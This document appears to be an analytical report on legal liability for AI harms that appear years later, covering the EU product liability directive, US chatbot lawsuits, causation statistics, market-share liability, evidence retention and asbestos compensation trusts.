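Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim over bad health advice printed in a newspaper. A chatbot's bad health advice is harder to classify, because the advice is information but the system that generated it is a product. A claimant would do better to argue that the system was unsafe than that its advice was wrong.

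Several companies may be liable for the same harm. A business counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on a product, or if it substantially modifies a product and then supplies it. The maker of a defective component is liable too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

The victim can collect the full sum from any of these companies, which then divide it among themselves. This is very useful for late harm, because only one of them still has to be in business. If a small companion app closes, a former user could sue the larger company whose model the app ran on. But she would have to show that the model was defective and made the app defective, and the larger company would probably blame the app's design.

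A hospital that only uses an AI scribe is not normally a manufacturer, so a patient who sued it over a false allergy record would have to rely on national law, usually by showing that someone was careless. Under the directive, a software maker cannot reduce what it owes by pointing out that a criminal exploited a security flaw, but it may owe less if the victim carelessly failed to install an update.

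Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes code on a public site is not liable, but a company that builds the code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code. Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the developer uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.

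It is less clear whether the exemption covers open-weight models. It applies to software whose source code developers share openly and which anyone can use, modify and pass on, but some model licences restrict these freedoms. A large company may also publish weights for free because it expects to earn money from related services, and courts will have to decide whether that is a commercial activity. If they decide it is not, a person harmed by a free model could claim only from whoever built it into a product.

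### Terms that cap or divert a claim

Even where the law allows a claim, a contract may limit its value or keep it out of court. An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private arbitrator. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration under terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. The company denied invoking that limit in her case. Minors can often cancel contracts, but arguing the point takes time. Arbitration is also usually private, so other users are less likely to notice that they have suffered the same harm.

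A contract between businesses, however, can limit how much one recovers from the other. Suppose a hospital pays $50,000 a year for an AI scribe under a contract that caps claims at one year's fees. If the hospital later owes an injured patient $2 million, it can recover at most $50,000 from the developer. The patient signed nothing, so the cap does not reduce the patient's claim. It leaves the hospital with nearly all the cost, which may give the developer less reason to be careful.

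The directive prohibits contract terms and national laws from limiting what a company owes an injured person under its rules. This prohibition applies only to losses the directive covers, so a bank's contract term that leaves a client with an agent's trading losses can still be valid, unless another law forbids it.

### Chatbot injury cases in the United States

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known chatbot case, Judge Conway distinguished defects in the app from the ideas it expresses, which gives later claimants reason to focus on design. Experts worry that chatbots' human-like manner, long conversations and memory for personal details may encourage users to form emotional bonds (Fortune, 2026). A claimant would call these features design choices, and the company would reply that the complaint is really about what the chatbot said, and that this is protected expression.

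Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Having a defendant like Google clearly helps when the app's own maker files for bankruptcy nine months later, although the settlement terms, including who paid, are confidential.

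The Character.AI and Google settlements provide no money for people who discover a harm later. They ended individual suits, and there is no certified class, settlement fund or public claim form, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. A class action can sometimes set money aside for people who have not yet come forward, which is not the purpose of a private settlement.

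Plaintiffs continue to file new suits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI is contesting a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). As of late October, no chatbot company had been held liable, so an injured person still has little idea what a US court would award. The known cases mostly concern deaths and injuries soon after the conversations, so they do not show how courts would treat harms that appear after ten years.

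Social media addiction is the closest parallel to dependence on AI. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a suit by US states over social media addiction, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Because states brought the case, it does not show that an individual teenager could prove the same harm. State lawyers can investigate a pattern across millions of users, which no single family can do.

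Two California laws passed in 2025 affect these claims. One lets people sue companion chatbot operators that breach certain safety duties and recover their actual losses or $1,000 per breach, whichever is greater. The other bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In September 2025, US Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

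### Getting evidence from the company

A late claimant rarely has the evidence they need, such as a company's test results or internal warnings. Under the EU directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the company may have to compile new documents and present technical material clearly. If it does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

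This duty covers only evidence that the company still has, so a developer that routinely deleted its chats years earlier would have nothing to disclose. If the law required the product to keep logs and the product could not do so, the court presumes a defect, which gives the claimant some help. Otherwise, a developer may be better off deleting old data on schedule.

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. They presume the causal link if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

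Another presumption could matter more for AI. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example and does not require the claimant to explain how the AI system works. This helps when nobody can fully explain a model, but it helps less when the harm could have other causes. A young woman whose depression might also be explained by ten years of schooling, friendships and family life would need statistical evidence about other users.

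A company can still escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. However, the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to update it. A company that runs a chatbot until 2035 could not rely solely on what scientists knew in 2027. The defence would be much stronger for published weights, which the developer may no longer control.

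### When the right to sue ends

The directive sets two time limits on a claim. The limitation period is three years, starting when the injured person knows, or should reasonably know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Because this is a discovery rule, the period does not start while the harm is hidden. The expiry period, the EU's name for a repose period, normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

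*EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) describes a French vaccine case that shows how the limitation period and the long-stop period interact. The claimant received a Sanofi Pasteur vaccine in March 2003, reported symptoms from 2004 and was diagnosed in 2008. An expert procedure ended in 2016 without establishing that the vaccine was the cause. The claimant sued in June 2020, more than 17 years after the injection.

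In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the ten-year cut-off in the old directive. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had argued against the cut-off for people whose disease is still progressing when the ten years end. In her view, an unconditional cut-off denied them the essence of their right to a remedy, according to a press release from the court. Her position had some support from a 2014 European Court of Human Rights ruling for the family of a Swiss asbestos victim whose claim had expired. Dilworth notes that this ruling had raised doubts about the EU cut-off.

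The Court of Justice answered that claimants could stop the ten-year period by suing before it ends. The law firm Linklaters mentions a declaratory action, which asks a court to state that someone is liable before the full loss is known. That might help a person whose illness is getting worse, but not someone who feels well. The Court of Justice also refused to delay the start of the three-year period until a disease has stabilised. That period starts once the damage has definitively appeared and the claimant knows, or should know, the other facts.

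The judgment still allows a victim to bring a separate claim under national law if the company was at fault, for example because it kept selling a product it knew to be defective. That claim is subject to national time limits, not the ten-year cut-off. A developer that kept running a chatbot after its own research had linked it to illness could therefore face claims after the ten years have passed, but the victim would have to prove what the developer knew.

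The hypothetical Character.AI user shows how a claim can expire before anyone discovers the harm. Suppose she lives in France and the app reached the EU market in October 2022. She used it from 2023 to 2025, and her psychologist links the harm to the app in 2033. Because the app predates the new directive, the old ten-year cut-off applies and her right to claim ends in October 2032. Her three-year limitation period would have run from 2033 to 2036, but her right has already expired. To keep her claim, she would have had to sue at 23, when she had no illness to show the court.

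She might reply that the old directive may not cover apps, in which case she would have needed another kind of claim from the start. She might also argue that each new version of the app is a separate product. If a court agreed, the ten years might run from the version she used in 2025, which would give her until 2035. Software companies release new versions so often that many claims could depend on this question.

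The new directive extends the cut-off to 25 years if the victim could not sue within ten years because a personal injury was slow to appear. If the same events happened five years later, the app would arrive in October 2027 and the diagnosis in 2038. Her final deadline would move from October 2037 to October 2052, and she would have three years from the diagnosis to sue.

However, the extension covers only injuries whose symptoms are slow to emerge. The French vaccine claimant had symptoms within about a year, so even the new rule might not have helped. A person who became depressed in 2028, but whose doctors learned only in 2038 that chatbots could cause depression, has a similar problem because the illness itself was not slow to emerge. A false allergy record that causes a reaction after 12 years probably falls outside the extension too, because the reaction itself is immediate.

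For a product that first reaches the EU market in January 2027, the results would probably be as follows.

| Late harm | Does the directive cover it? | Final deadline to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Depression that emerges years after chatbot use | Yes, if medically recognised | January 2037, or January 2052 if latency prevented an earlier suit |
| Allergic reaction caused by an old error in a record | Yes, if the AI scribe was defective | January 2037 |
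| Private files destroyed through a security flaw | Yes | January 2037 |
| A hospital's corrupted records | No | None |
| A doctor's lost skill | No, unless it involves an injury | None |

A substantial modification, which can come from a software update or an AI system's continued learning, starts a new ten-year period. Ordinary updates do not. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes or increases the hazard. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might qualify, but a developer that foresaw such replacements in its first assessment could argue that the original ten-year period still applies.

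### Progress in national parliaments

A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress, including Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in the week of 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky reports.

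An injured person cannot normally rely on a directive alone to sue a private company, although courts should interpret existing national law to fit the directive where they can. If a country passes the law implementing the directive late and does not backdate it, products sold in the meantime may remain under the old rules. If the harm is an illness that develops slowly, people might not notice this gap until the 2030s.

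National laws will also differ. Finland excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed easier tests for claimants who struggle to prove their case, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows these tests. Payment for pain and suffering also depends on national law, which could make a large difference to a psychiatric claim with few medical bills. Britain is no longer bound by EU changes and still has the ten-year cut-off. Dilworth expects Britain's Law Commission to consult on reform.

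Europe has no common rules on AI liability for cases outside the directive. The EU withdrew a separate proposal, and EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over reviving it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

The new directive does not require companies to buy insurance or set money aside for future claims. If the liable companies are insolvent or have closed, countries may use or create compensation schemes for particular sectors, preferably without public money. Because these schemes are optional, a victim could meet every deadline, win in court and still receive nothing.

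## Proving the cause after years have passed

A claimant who sues in time must still prove that the product caused the harm. Courts treat this as two issues. General causation is whether the product can cause this kind of harm. Individual causation, also called specific causation, is whether it caused the claimant's harm.

Smoking shows why individual causation is harder to prove. In the 1950s, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about 10 times the rate of non-smokers. This helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but it could not show why any particular smoker fell ill, because non-smokers also get the disease. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for US judges, warns that inferring the cause of one person's illness from a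 study of groups goes beyond the limits of epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Courts still make this inference because they have to decide individual cases and often have no better evidence.

For AI, even general causation is unsettled. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) describes three sciences that courts rely on in cases about toxic substances. Exposure science estimates the dose, toxicology tests what a dose does to animals and cells, and epidemiology compares groups of people. Animal and cell tests are no use for chatbots, and it is unclear what would count as a dose. Minutes of use are easy to count, but an hour of homework help and an hour of intimate role-play are probably very different exposures.

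### Harms with one cause and harms with many

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs, is rare in people who have never breathed asbestos, so the diagnosis is strong evidence of the cause. Lawyers call such an illness a signature disease. Asbestos can also cause lung cancer, but so can tobacco, radon and air pollution, and the tumour does not usually show which was responsible.

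Like lung cancer, depression has many possible causes, even when it follows years of chatbot use. A doctor's loss of skill could likewise come from age, fatigue or a heavier workload.

Errors in records and security flaws are easier to link to an injury. If a nurse gives penicillin to an allergic patient because the record lists no known allergies, the entry clearly led to the reaction. Investigators can also often work out which flaw a thief used to enter a hospital's system. Finding out where the defect came from is harder. A note that turns a stomach drug into "plant care" almost certainly came from software, but either software or a tired human could have left out an allergy. Investigators can rarely tell from a flaw in a program whether a person or an AI tool wrote it, let alone which tool.

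### The probability of causation

When a harm has many causes, experts often start from the relative risk (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. They then estimate the probability that the exposure caused a particular person's illness:

$$\text{Probability of causation} = \frac{RR-1}{RR}$$

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who never used a companion chatbot in their teens are depressed at 24, compared with 150 of every 1,000 heavy users. The relative risk is 1.5. If the chatbot accounts for the extra 50 cases, the probability that it caused a given heavy user's depression is 50 out of 150, or 33%. If instead 300 of every 1,000 heavy users are depressed, the relative risk is 3 and the probability is 200 out of 300, or 67%. These numbers are invented, as no study has yet measured such a risk for chatbots.

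Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. The formula gives a probability above 50% when the RR is above 2, so a user would win at 3 and lose at 1.5. According to Green and colleagues, some US courts require an RR above 2, while others treat it as one piece of evidence among several. According to Schachtman Law's critical review, *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, the manual's 2025 edition carries over much of their chapter.

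The threshold can also depend on how long the illness took to appear. In a 1982 case about a swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, a federal court applied the doubling rule to cases "of that latency period", quoted in Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*. So the same product could meet the threshold for illnesses that appear early but not for those that appear late.

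In the Polish colonoscopy study, the share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Even if the AI tool caused the whole fall, whether a patient with a missed adenoma would win her case depends on how many patients really had one. If 40% did, doctors missed adenomas in 11.6% of patients before the fall and 17.6% after, a relative risk of about 1.5. A patient whose adenoma was missed in the later group would have a 34% chance that AI was the reason, and she would lose. If only 33% of patients had an adenoma, the relative risk would be 2.3 and the probability 57%, so she would win. Nobody knows the true share, because the examinations could not count the adenomas that doctors missed.

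### Where the formula fails

Even with accurate figures and well-matched groups, the formula gives only the minimum probability of causation. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates this with a hypothetical trial in which 30% of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% without it. The formula gives a 60% probability that aspirin cured someone who took it and recovered, but the same data fit any probability from 60% to 100%. The formula assumes that everyone who would have recovered without aspirin also recovers with it. If aspirin prevented some of those recoveries, it must have cured more of the other people for the recovery rate to reach 30%.

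This matters for chatbots, which may comfort some users and harm others. In the example with an RR of 1.5, suppose the chatbot prevented depression in 40 of the 100 people who would otherwise have had it and caused it in 90 others. There would still be 150 depressed users, but the chatbot would have caused 60% of the cases, not 33%. An RR below 2 therefore does not prove that the product was probably harmless to the claimant, as *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) also points out. But the claimant has the burden of proof, so she would still need evidence that the chatbot protected other people.

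An average can also hide a much higher risk in a vulnerable group. Green and colleagues quote an example in which an RR of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for 10% of people with a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. The formula gives 80% for the vulnerable group and 9% for the rest. If isolated teenagers were the vulnerable group, a claimant who could show she had been isolated might win even though the average user would lose. Ruling out another cause also helps. If genes account for half of the ordinary cases of an illness and a claimant does not carry them, an RR just above 1.5 may be enough.

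The claimant must also resemble the people in the study. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI experiment averaged about five minutes a day, so their results are weak evidence about a girl who spent hours a day on Character.AI. A product may also make an illness start earlier in someone who would have developed it anyway. If chatbots caused depression at 24 in people who would otherwise have developed it by 40, a count of everyone who had been depressed by 40 would give an RR of 1. The formula would then give a probability of causation of zero, even though each of these people had lost years of health.

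Causes can also work together. Green and colleagues put the relative risk of lung cancer at about 10 for smoking, 5 for asbestos and 50 to 60 for both. If it is 50 for both, then for a smoker exposed to asbestos, removing the asbestos would cut the risk by 80%, and removing the cigarettes would cut it by 90%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many of these cancers needed both causes. A company therefore can't rule out its chatbot as a cause of a teenager's depression just by showing that loneliness contributed to it.

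All these calculations assume that the relative risk (RR) reflects cause and effect. The RR would be too high if people who are already lonely use chatbots more. Dawid and colleagues describe how researchers can sometimes deal with this problem by combining a randomised trial with records of ordinary behaviour. An equivalent trial for late harm would require randomly chosen people to avoid chatbots for years, and many would probably drop out or use them anyway.

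### Dividing the bill when the maker is unknown

Sometimes people know what caused a harm but can't identify the company responsible. From the 1940s until 1971, doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. It caused a rare cancer in some of the patients' daughters at least 10 or 12 years after exposure. About 200 companies had made the drug, and many daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken.

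In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California created market-share liability by a four-to-three vote. A daughter could sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already been dismissed from the case because it did not start making DES until after the plaintiff was born.

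Suppose a court awards a victim $1 million and divides it among the makers by market share. Company A had 50% of the market, B had 30%, C had 10%, and the makers of the remaining 10% have closed. A pays $500,000, B pays $300,000 and C pays $100,000, which leaves the victim $100,000 short. If B is also bankrupt, she receives only $600,000. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California confirmed that no company has to cover another's share and refused to increase the remaining shares to fill the gap. The longer a harm takes to appear, the more such gaps are likely.

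In 2006 Britain's highest court ruled that each negligent employer in a mesothelioma case owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for that disease within months, so a victim can collect the full sum from any one of those employers.

Justice Frank Richardson, who dissented in *Sindell*, objected that a company might have to pay even when it very probably had not caused the plaintiff's injury. In the example, there is a 90% chance that C did not make the pills. He also complained that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share, and that the companies were no better able to disprove causation than the daughters were to prove it. The majority replied that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills caused.

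That reply depends on the pills being identical. AI products differ, and a chatbot user usually knows which app she used. Market-share liability would be more useful for security flaws, but sales alone would be a poor way to divide the bill. Suppose AI tool A wrote 60% of a program and left one serious flaw per 10,000 lines, while tool B wrote 40% and left three. Tool B would be responsible for two-thirds of the flaws. Courts would need a flaw rate for each tool, and probably for each version, and the developers would surely dispute those rates.

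### Paying in proportion to the probability

If the company is known but the cause is uncertain, a court could award each claimant a share of their loss equal to the probability that the company caused it. The table applies this rule and the usual one to 1,000 heavy chatbot users, using the earlier figures and a loss of $90,000 per depressed user.

| | RR = 1.5 | RR = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed users | 150 | 300 |
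| Cases the chatbot caused | 50 | 200 |
| Loss the chatbot caused | $4.5 million | $18 million |
| Payment if courts require more than 50% | $0 | $27 million |
| Payment in proportion to probability | $4.5 million | $18 million |

Proportional payment makes the company's total bill match the harm it caused, which gives the company a better reason to be careful. The US judge Richard Posner has argued for this approach, but Green and colleagues reported in 2011 that courts had not adopted it for toxic substances.

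Individual victims may find the result unfair. At an RR of 1.5, each of the 50 people whom the chatbot harmed receives only $30,000, and 100 people whom it did not harm receive the same amount. Nobody can tell the two groups apart, so any rule based on these data will make mistakes. Low RRs also create practical problems. An RR of 1.05 would entitle every depressed user to about 5% of their loss, and legal costs could exceed many of these payments. Such small increases in risk are also the most likely to come from flaws in a study. A minimum RR or a fixed schedule of payments would reduce both problems.

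### Claims for monitoring before illness

A monitoring claim is for the cost of medical checks for people who are not yet ill but were put at risk by a product. In *Sindell*, the plaintiff asked the DES companies to set up free testing clinics in California for other daughters of women who had taken DES. Women with adenosis, a precancerous condition linked to DES, needed examinations twice a year.

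US states disagree about whether people exposed to a toxic substance can recover the cost of medical checks before they become ill. California's Supreme Court allowed such claims in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993) when the exposure makes checks reasonably necessary, and it told courts to consider whether early detection would help. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused a lump sum for checks to a railway worker who had breathed asbestos but had no symptoms. The majority worried that tens of millions of people might bring similar claims and use up money that sick people needed.

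The same objection applies to AI, because monitoring everyone could leave nothing for those who fall ill. A single $100 checkup for each of the 2.1 million minors' accounts on Character.AI would cost $210 million, four times the winning bids for the company's assets.

Medical checks are worth paying for only if they lead to useful treatment. Depression screening often would, but a developer would argue that doctors already offer it to young people who have never used a chatbot. The case is stronger for patients whose doctors may have missed an adenoma, because a repeat colonoscopy can prevent cancer. A court-supervised fund that pays only for completed checks would cost less than giving everyone a lump sum. People who use the fund would need to keep the right to sue if they later fall ill.

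### Keeping the evidence

Courts can also presume the cause and require the company to disprove it, as the EU directive does in some cases. Asbestos trusts go further and accept a diagnosis with proof of exposure. Justice Richardson's objection applies here too, because a presumption decides the case when neither side has any evidence.

A presumption is easier to defend when one side controlled the evidence. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that developers or deployers keep tamper-evident logs of what users ask an AI agent to do, what it does and which actions they approve. If the logs are missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the company's case, or make the company disprove the claim. Yao recognises that letting a likely defendant hold the main evidence creates a conflict of interest. The proposal would work best for a discrete action, such as an unauthorised payment.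 A chat log can show what a teenager and a chatbot wrote to each other, but not how the teenager would have fared without the chatbot.

Companies keep logs for much less time than a late harm may take to appear. In 2025 OpenAI's policy was normally to erase a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep chats for up to five years if users let it train models on them, and for 30 days if they did not. The EU's AI Act requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk to be kept for at least six months. Even five years would be too short for the hypothetical Character.AI user, who needs her chats eight to ten years later.

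An AI company has enough storage to keep every user's conversations. If she exchanged 5,000 words a day with the app for two years, the text would take up about 22 megabytes. The same amount for all 2.1 million accounts would take up about 46 terabytes, which is small for an AI company.

The main drawback of keeping chats is the risk to users' privacy. A teenager's chats may describe her sexuality, her family and her thoughts of suicide, and thieves, buyers of the AI company or opposing lawyers could obtain them. In May 2025 a New York judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have erased, because news publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case in which the users had no part. The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but a later order required OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

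A developer could reduce the danger of keeping records by storing only the dates and length of each session, the model version and any safety warnings, and deleting the conversations. That would prove that a person used the chatbot, but not what it said. Alternatively, an independent custodian could store the full conversations, encrypted, and give the user the only key, but she might lose it within ten years. Either way, someone would have to pay for the storage after the developer closed.

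A log is more useful if experts can test the model that produced it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That commitment is valuable, but it would not protect a claimant if the company failed. Experts would also need to restore the versions of the chatbot's hidden instructions, safety filters, settings and memory of the user that were in use on the relevant day, because these also affect its behaviour.

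Even if the original model is still available, it may answer the same message differently each time. If it gives a dangerous reply once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 tests will not produce one. Publishing the model's weights helps, because anyone can keep a copy and test it decades later. But users can alter the model, so a claimant would still have to show which version harmed her.

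The most useful record for AI-written code is its provenance: which tool and version wrote each part, who changed it and who approved it. Software teams already keep a history of changes, which let investigators trace the Log4Shell flaw back to 2013. This history usually names the person who added the code, but it doesn't show that they copied it from a chatbot unless they said so. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose mapping how developers, companies that adapt models, deployers and users each contributed to a harm. For old code, such a map would be mostly guesswork unless someone had recorded the code's provenance at the time.

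Claims over lost skill need a measure of the person's skill from before they started using AI. Hospitals that routinely record how often each doctor finds adenomas already have something close to this, but one doctor's figures are very noisy. The 19 doctors in the Polish study averaged about 42 unaided examinations each before the tool arrived, so few that chance alone could move a doctor's detection rate by about 14 percentage points in either direction, which would hide a 6-point fall. Detecting that fall reliably in one doctor would take roughly 800 examinations before the tool arrived and another 800 after.

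## Trusts set up by bankrupt asbestos companies

An asbestos trust takes over a bankrupt company's asbestos debts, and the company carries on without them. The trust pays people who have a listed disease and proof of exposure to the company's asbestos, which avoids much of the dispute over causation.

Asbestos trusts began with Johns-Manville, once the largest US asbestos company. When it filed for bankruptcy in 1982, it faced 12,500 lawsuits and expected another 50,000 to 100,000, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *DBMP LLC v. Delaware Claims Processing Facility, LLC* (2025). An ordinary Chapter 11 case deals only with "claims" against the company, and people who had breathed asbestos but were not yet ill arguably had no claim, as vLex's *Third Circuit Weighs In On Scope Of Section 524(g)(4) Injunction* explains. If those people had been able to sue the company after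 it left bankruptcy, it could never have reorganised.

Manville's plan created a trust in 1988 to pay both present and future victims, and a court order directed all their claims to the trust. In 1994 Congress wrote this arrangement into the US Bankruptcy Code as section 524(g). According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, a federal appeals court later concluded that Congress had been especially concerned about the long latency of asbestos disease.

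### From lawsuits to a trust

*Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, describes how these trusts are set up. Filing under Chapter 11 stops all lawsuits against the company. Committees of creditors, including one for asbestos victims, then negotiate a plan with the company and often with its insurers. The victims vote on the plan, and both a bankruptcy court and a federal district court must approve it. After that, anyone with an asbestos claim against the company must take it to the trust.

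The order that redirects the claims is called a channeling injunction. Section 524(g) of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* allows one only if the court finds that the company is likely to face substantial future demands whose number, size and timing nobody can determine. The court must also find that lawsuits outside the plan would threaten its fairness. The injunction can protect the company and its owners, managers, lenders and insurers. This protection gives insurers and parent companies a reason to contribute, since a parent company will pay far more to end all its asbestos lawsuits than to end only some.

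At least 75% of the victims who vote must support the plan. Future claimants cannot vote, since most of them do not know that they will fall ill. For the injunction to bind them, the court must appoint a legal representative to protect their interests. The court must also decide that shielding each company or person named in the injunction is fair to future claimants, given what each is contributing.

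The company must fund the trust at least partly with its own shares or other securities and a promise of future payments. The trust must also own a majority of the voting shares of the company, its parent or a subsidiary, or have the right to acquire them if specified events occur. Victims can therefore benefit if the company recovers. In one case, a bankruptcy court accepted a trust that received 80% of the company's equity, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute article *Combustion Engineering*. Manville's trust started with shares, debt instruments, insurance money and cash worth $2.05 billion, according to Senate testimony by Austern (2002).

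The Combustion Engineering case also shows how a company can get around the vote. Before filing, it set up a separate trust that paid many existing claimants most of what it owed them but left a small part unpaid. This unpaid part, called a stub claim, let them vote on a plan whose costs would fall mainly on other people. In 2004 a federal appeals court overturned the plan, partly because it had doubts about these votes.

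### How a trust handles one claim

Suppose a retired shipyard worker learns at 68 that he has mesothelioma. He sends the trust a medical report and evidence that he worked with or near the company's products. Social Security records can show where he worked, and invoices or sworn statements from former colleagues can show which products the shipyard used. The trust may have to accept indirect evidence because employers' records from 40 years earlier often no longer exist.

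The trust places his claim in a queue, usually in order of arrival, and a reviewer checks it against the trust's published criteria. If evidence is missing, the trust sends the claim back. He does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that this company's asbestos, rather than another's, caused the cancer.

A claimant can usually choose between expedited and individual review. In an expedited review, every eligible claim for the same disease has the same scheduled value. In an individual review, the trust considers the claimant's circumstances, such as dependants, suffering and what similar victims have won in the local courts, and the result can be higher or lower than the scheduled value. GAO found that only 2% to 3% of claims went through individual review.

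The trust then makes an offer and asks him to sign a release. If he rejects the offer, he can go through arbitration or another form of dispute resolution, and then sue the trust. If he accepts, he receives the value of his claim multiplied by the trust's payment percentage, the share it can afford to pay while keeping enough for later claimants. For a $100,000 claim and a payment percentage of 44%, he would receive $44,000.

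Most asbestos victims were exposed to several companies' products, so they can claim from several trusts and also sue companies that are still solvent. *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts*, a 2010 report from the research organisation RAND, looked at 26 large trusts and found that the median scheduled payment for mesothelioma, after applying the payment percentage, was $27,000 per trust. Lawyers typically took about a quarter of an award.

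### Setting the payment percentage

A trust calculates the payment percentage as follows:

$$\text{Payment percentage} = \frac{\text{assets available for claims}}{\text{present value of forecast claims}}$$

Present value is the amount the trust would need today to pay a future claim. If investments grow 4% a year faster than the value of claims, a $100,000 claim due in 25 years has a present value of about $37,500. The trust therefore has to forecast both how many people will claim and when. The rules of the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2021), which pays claims against a bankrupt maker of building products, also require its trustees to consider running costs and how easily they can sell the trust's assets.

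Suppose a trust has $1,000 million and expects 20,000 claims of $100,000 each, with all figures in present value. The claims total $2,000 million, so the trust pays 50%, or $50,000 per claim. After 8,000 payments, it has spent $400 million and has $600 million left. It originally expected 12,000 more claims at this point, but now forecasts 24,000. These are worth $2,400 million, so the payment percentage falls to 25% and each remaining claimant receives $25,000.

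If the trust had known from the beginning that 32,000 people would claim, it could have paid everyone 31.25%. As it was, each of the first 8,000 received $18,750 too much and each of the other 24,000 received $6,250 too little. The trust can't realistically ask the first group for the money back.

Starting with a low percentage avoids this problem, because a trust can top up earlier payments if the forecast turns out to be too high. Section 524(g) lists supplemental payments among the methods a trust may use. But a low starting percentage protects future claimants partly by paying less to people who are dying now. Mesothelioma typically kills people within a year or two of diagnosis, so a top-up five years later would usually go to the family.

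### The Manville trust's forecasts

The Manville trust paid claims in full when it opened in 1988. Within a year it had received more than 100,000 claims, at least as many as its founders had expected over its entire life. In 1990 a court declared that the trust did not have enough money for everyone. The trust then stopped paying everyone except people who were extremely ill or in financial hardship. It resumed general payments in 1995, at 10% of each claim's value. In 2001 another surge of claims led it to cut the rate to 5%.

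The trust's chief financial officer described these mistakes to a Senate committee in 2005. The table shows the main forecasts from his testimony (Lederer 2005, in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*). The forecasts from 1993 onwards count only future claims.

| Year of forecast | Claims expected | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 45,000 | 30,000 to 120,000 |
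| 1986 | No single figure | 83,000 to 100,000 |
| 1993 | 302,000 | None |
| 1997 | 550,000 | None |
| 2001 | 1,422,000 | 748,000 to 2,685,000 |
| 2005 | About 900,000 | 600,000 to 1,500,000 |

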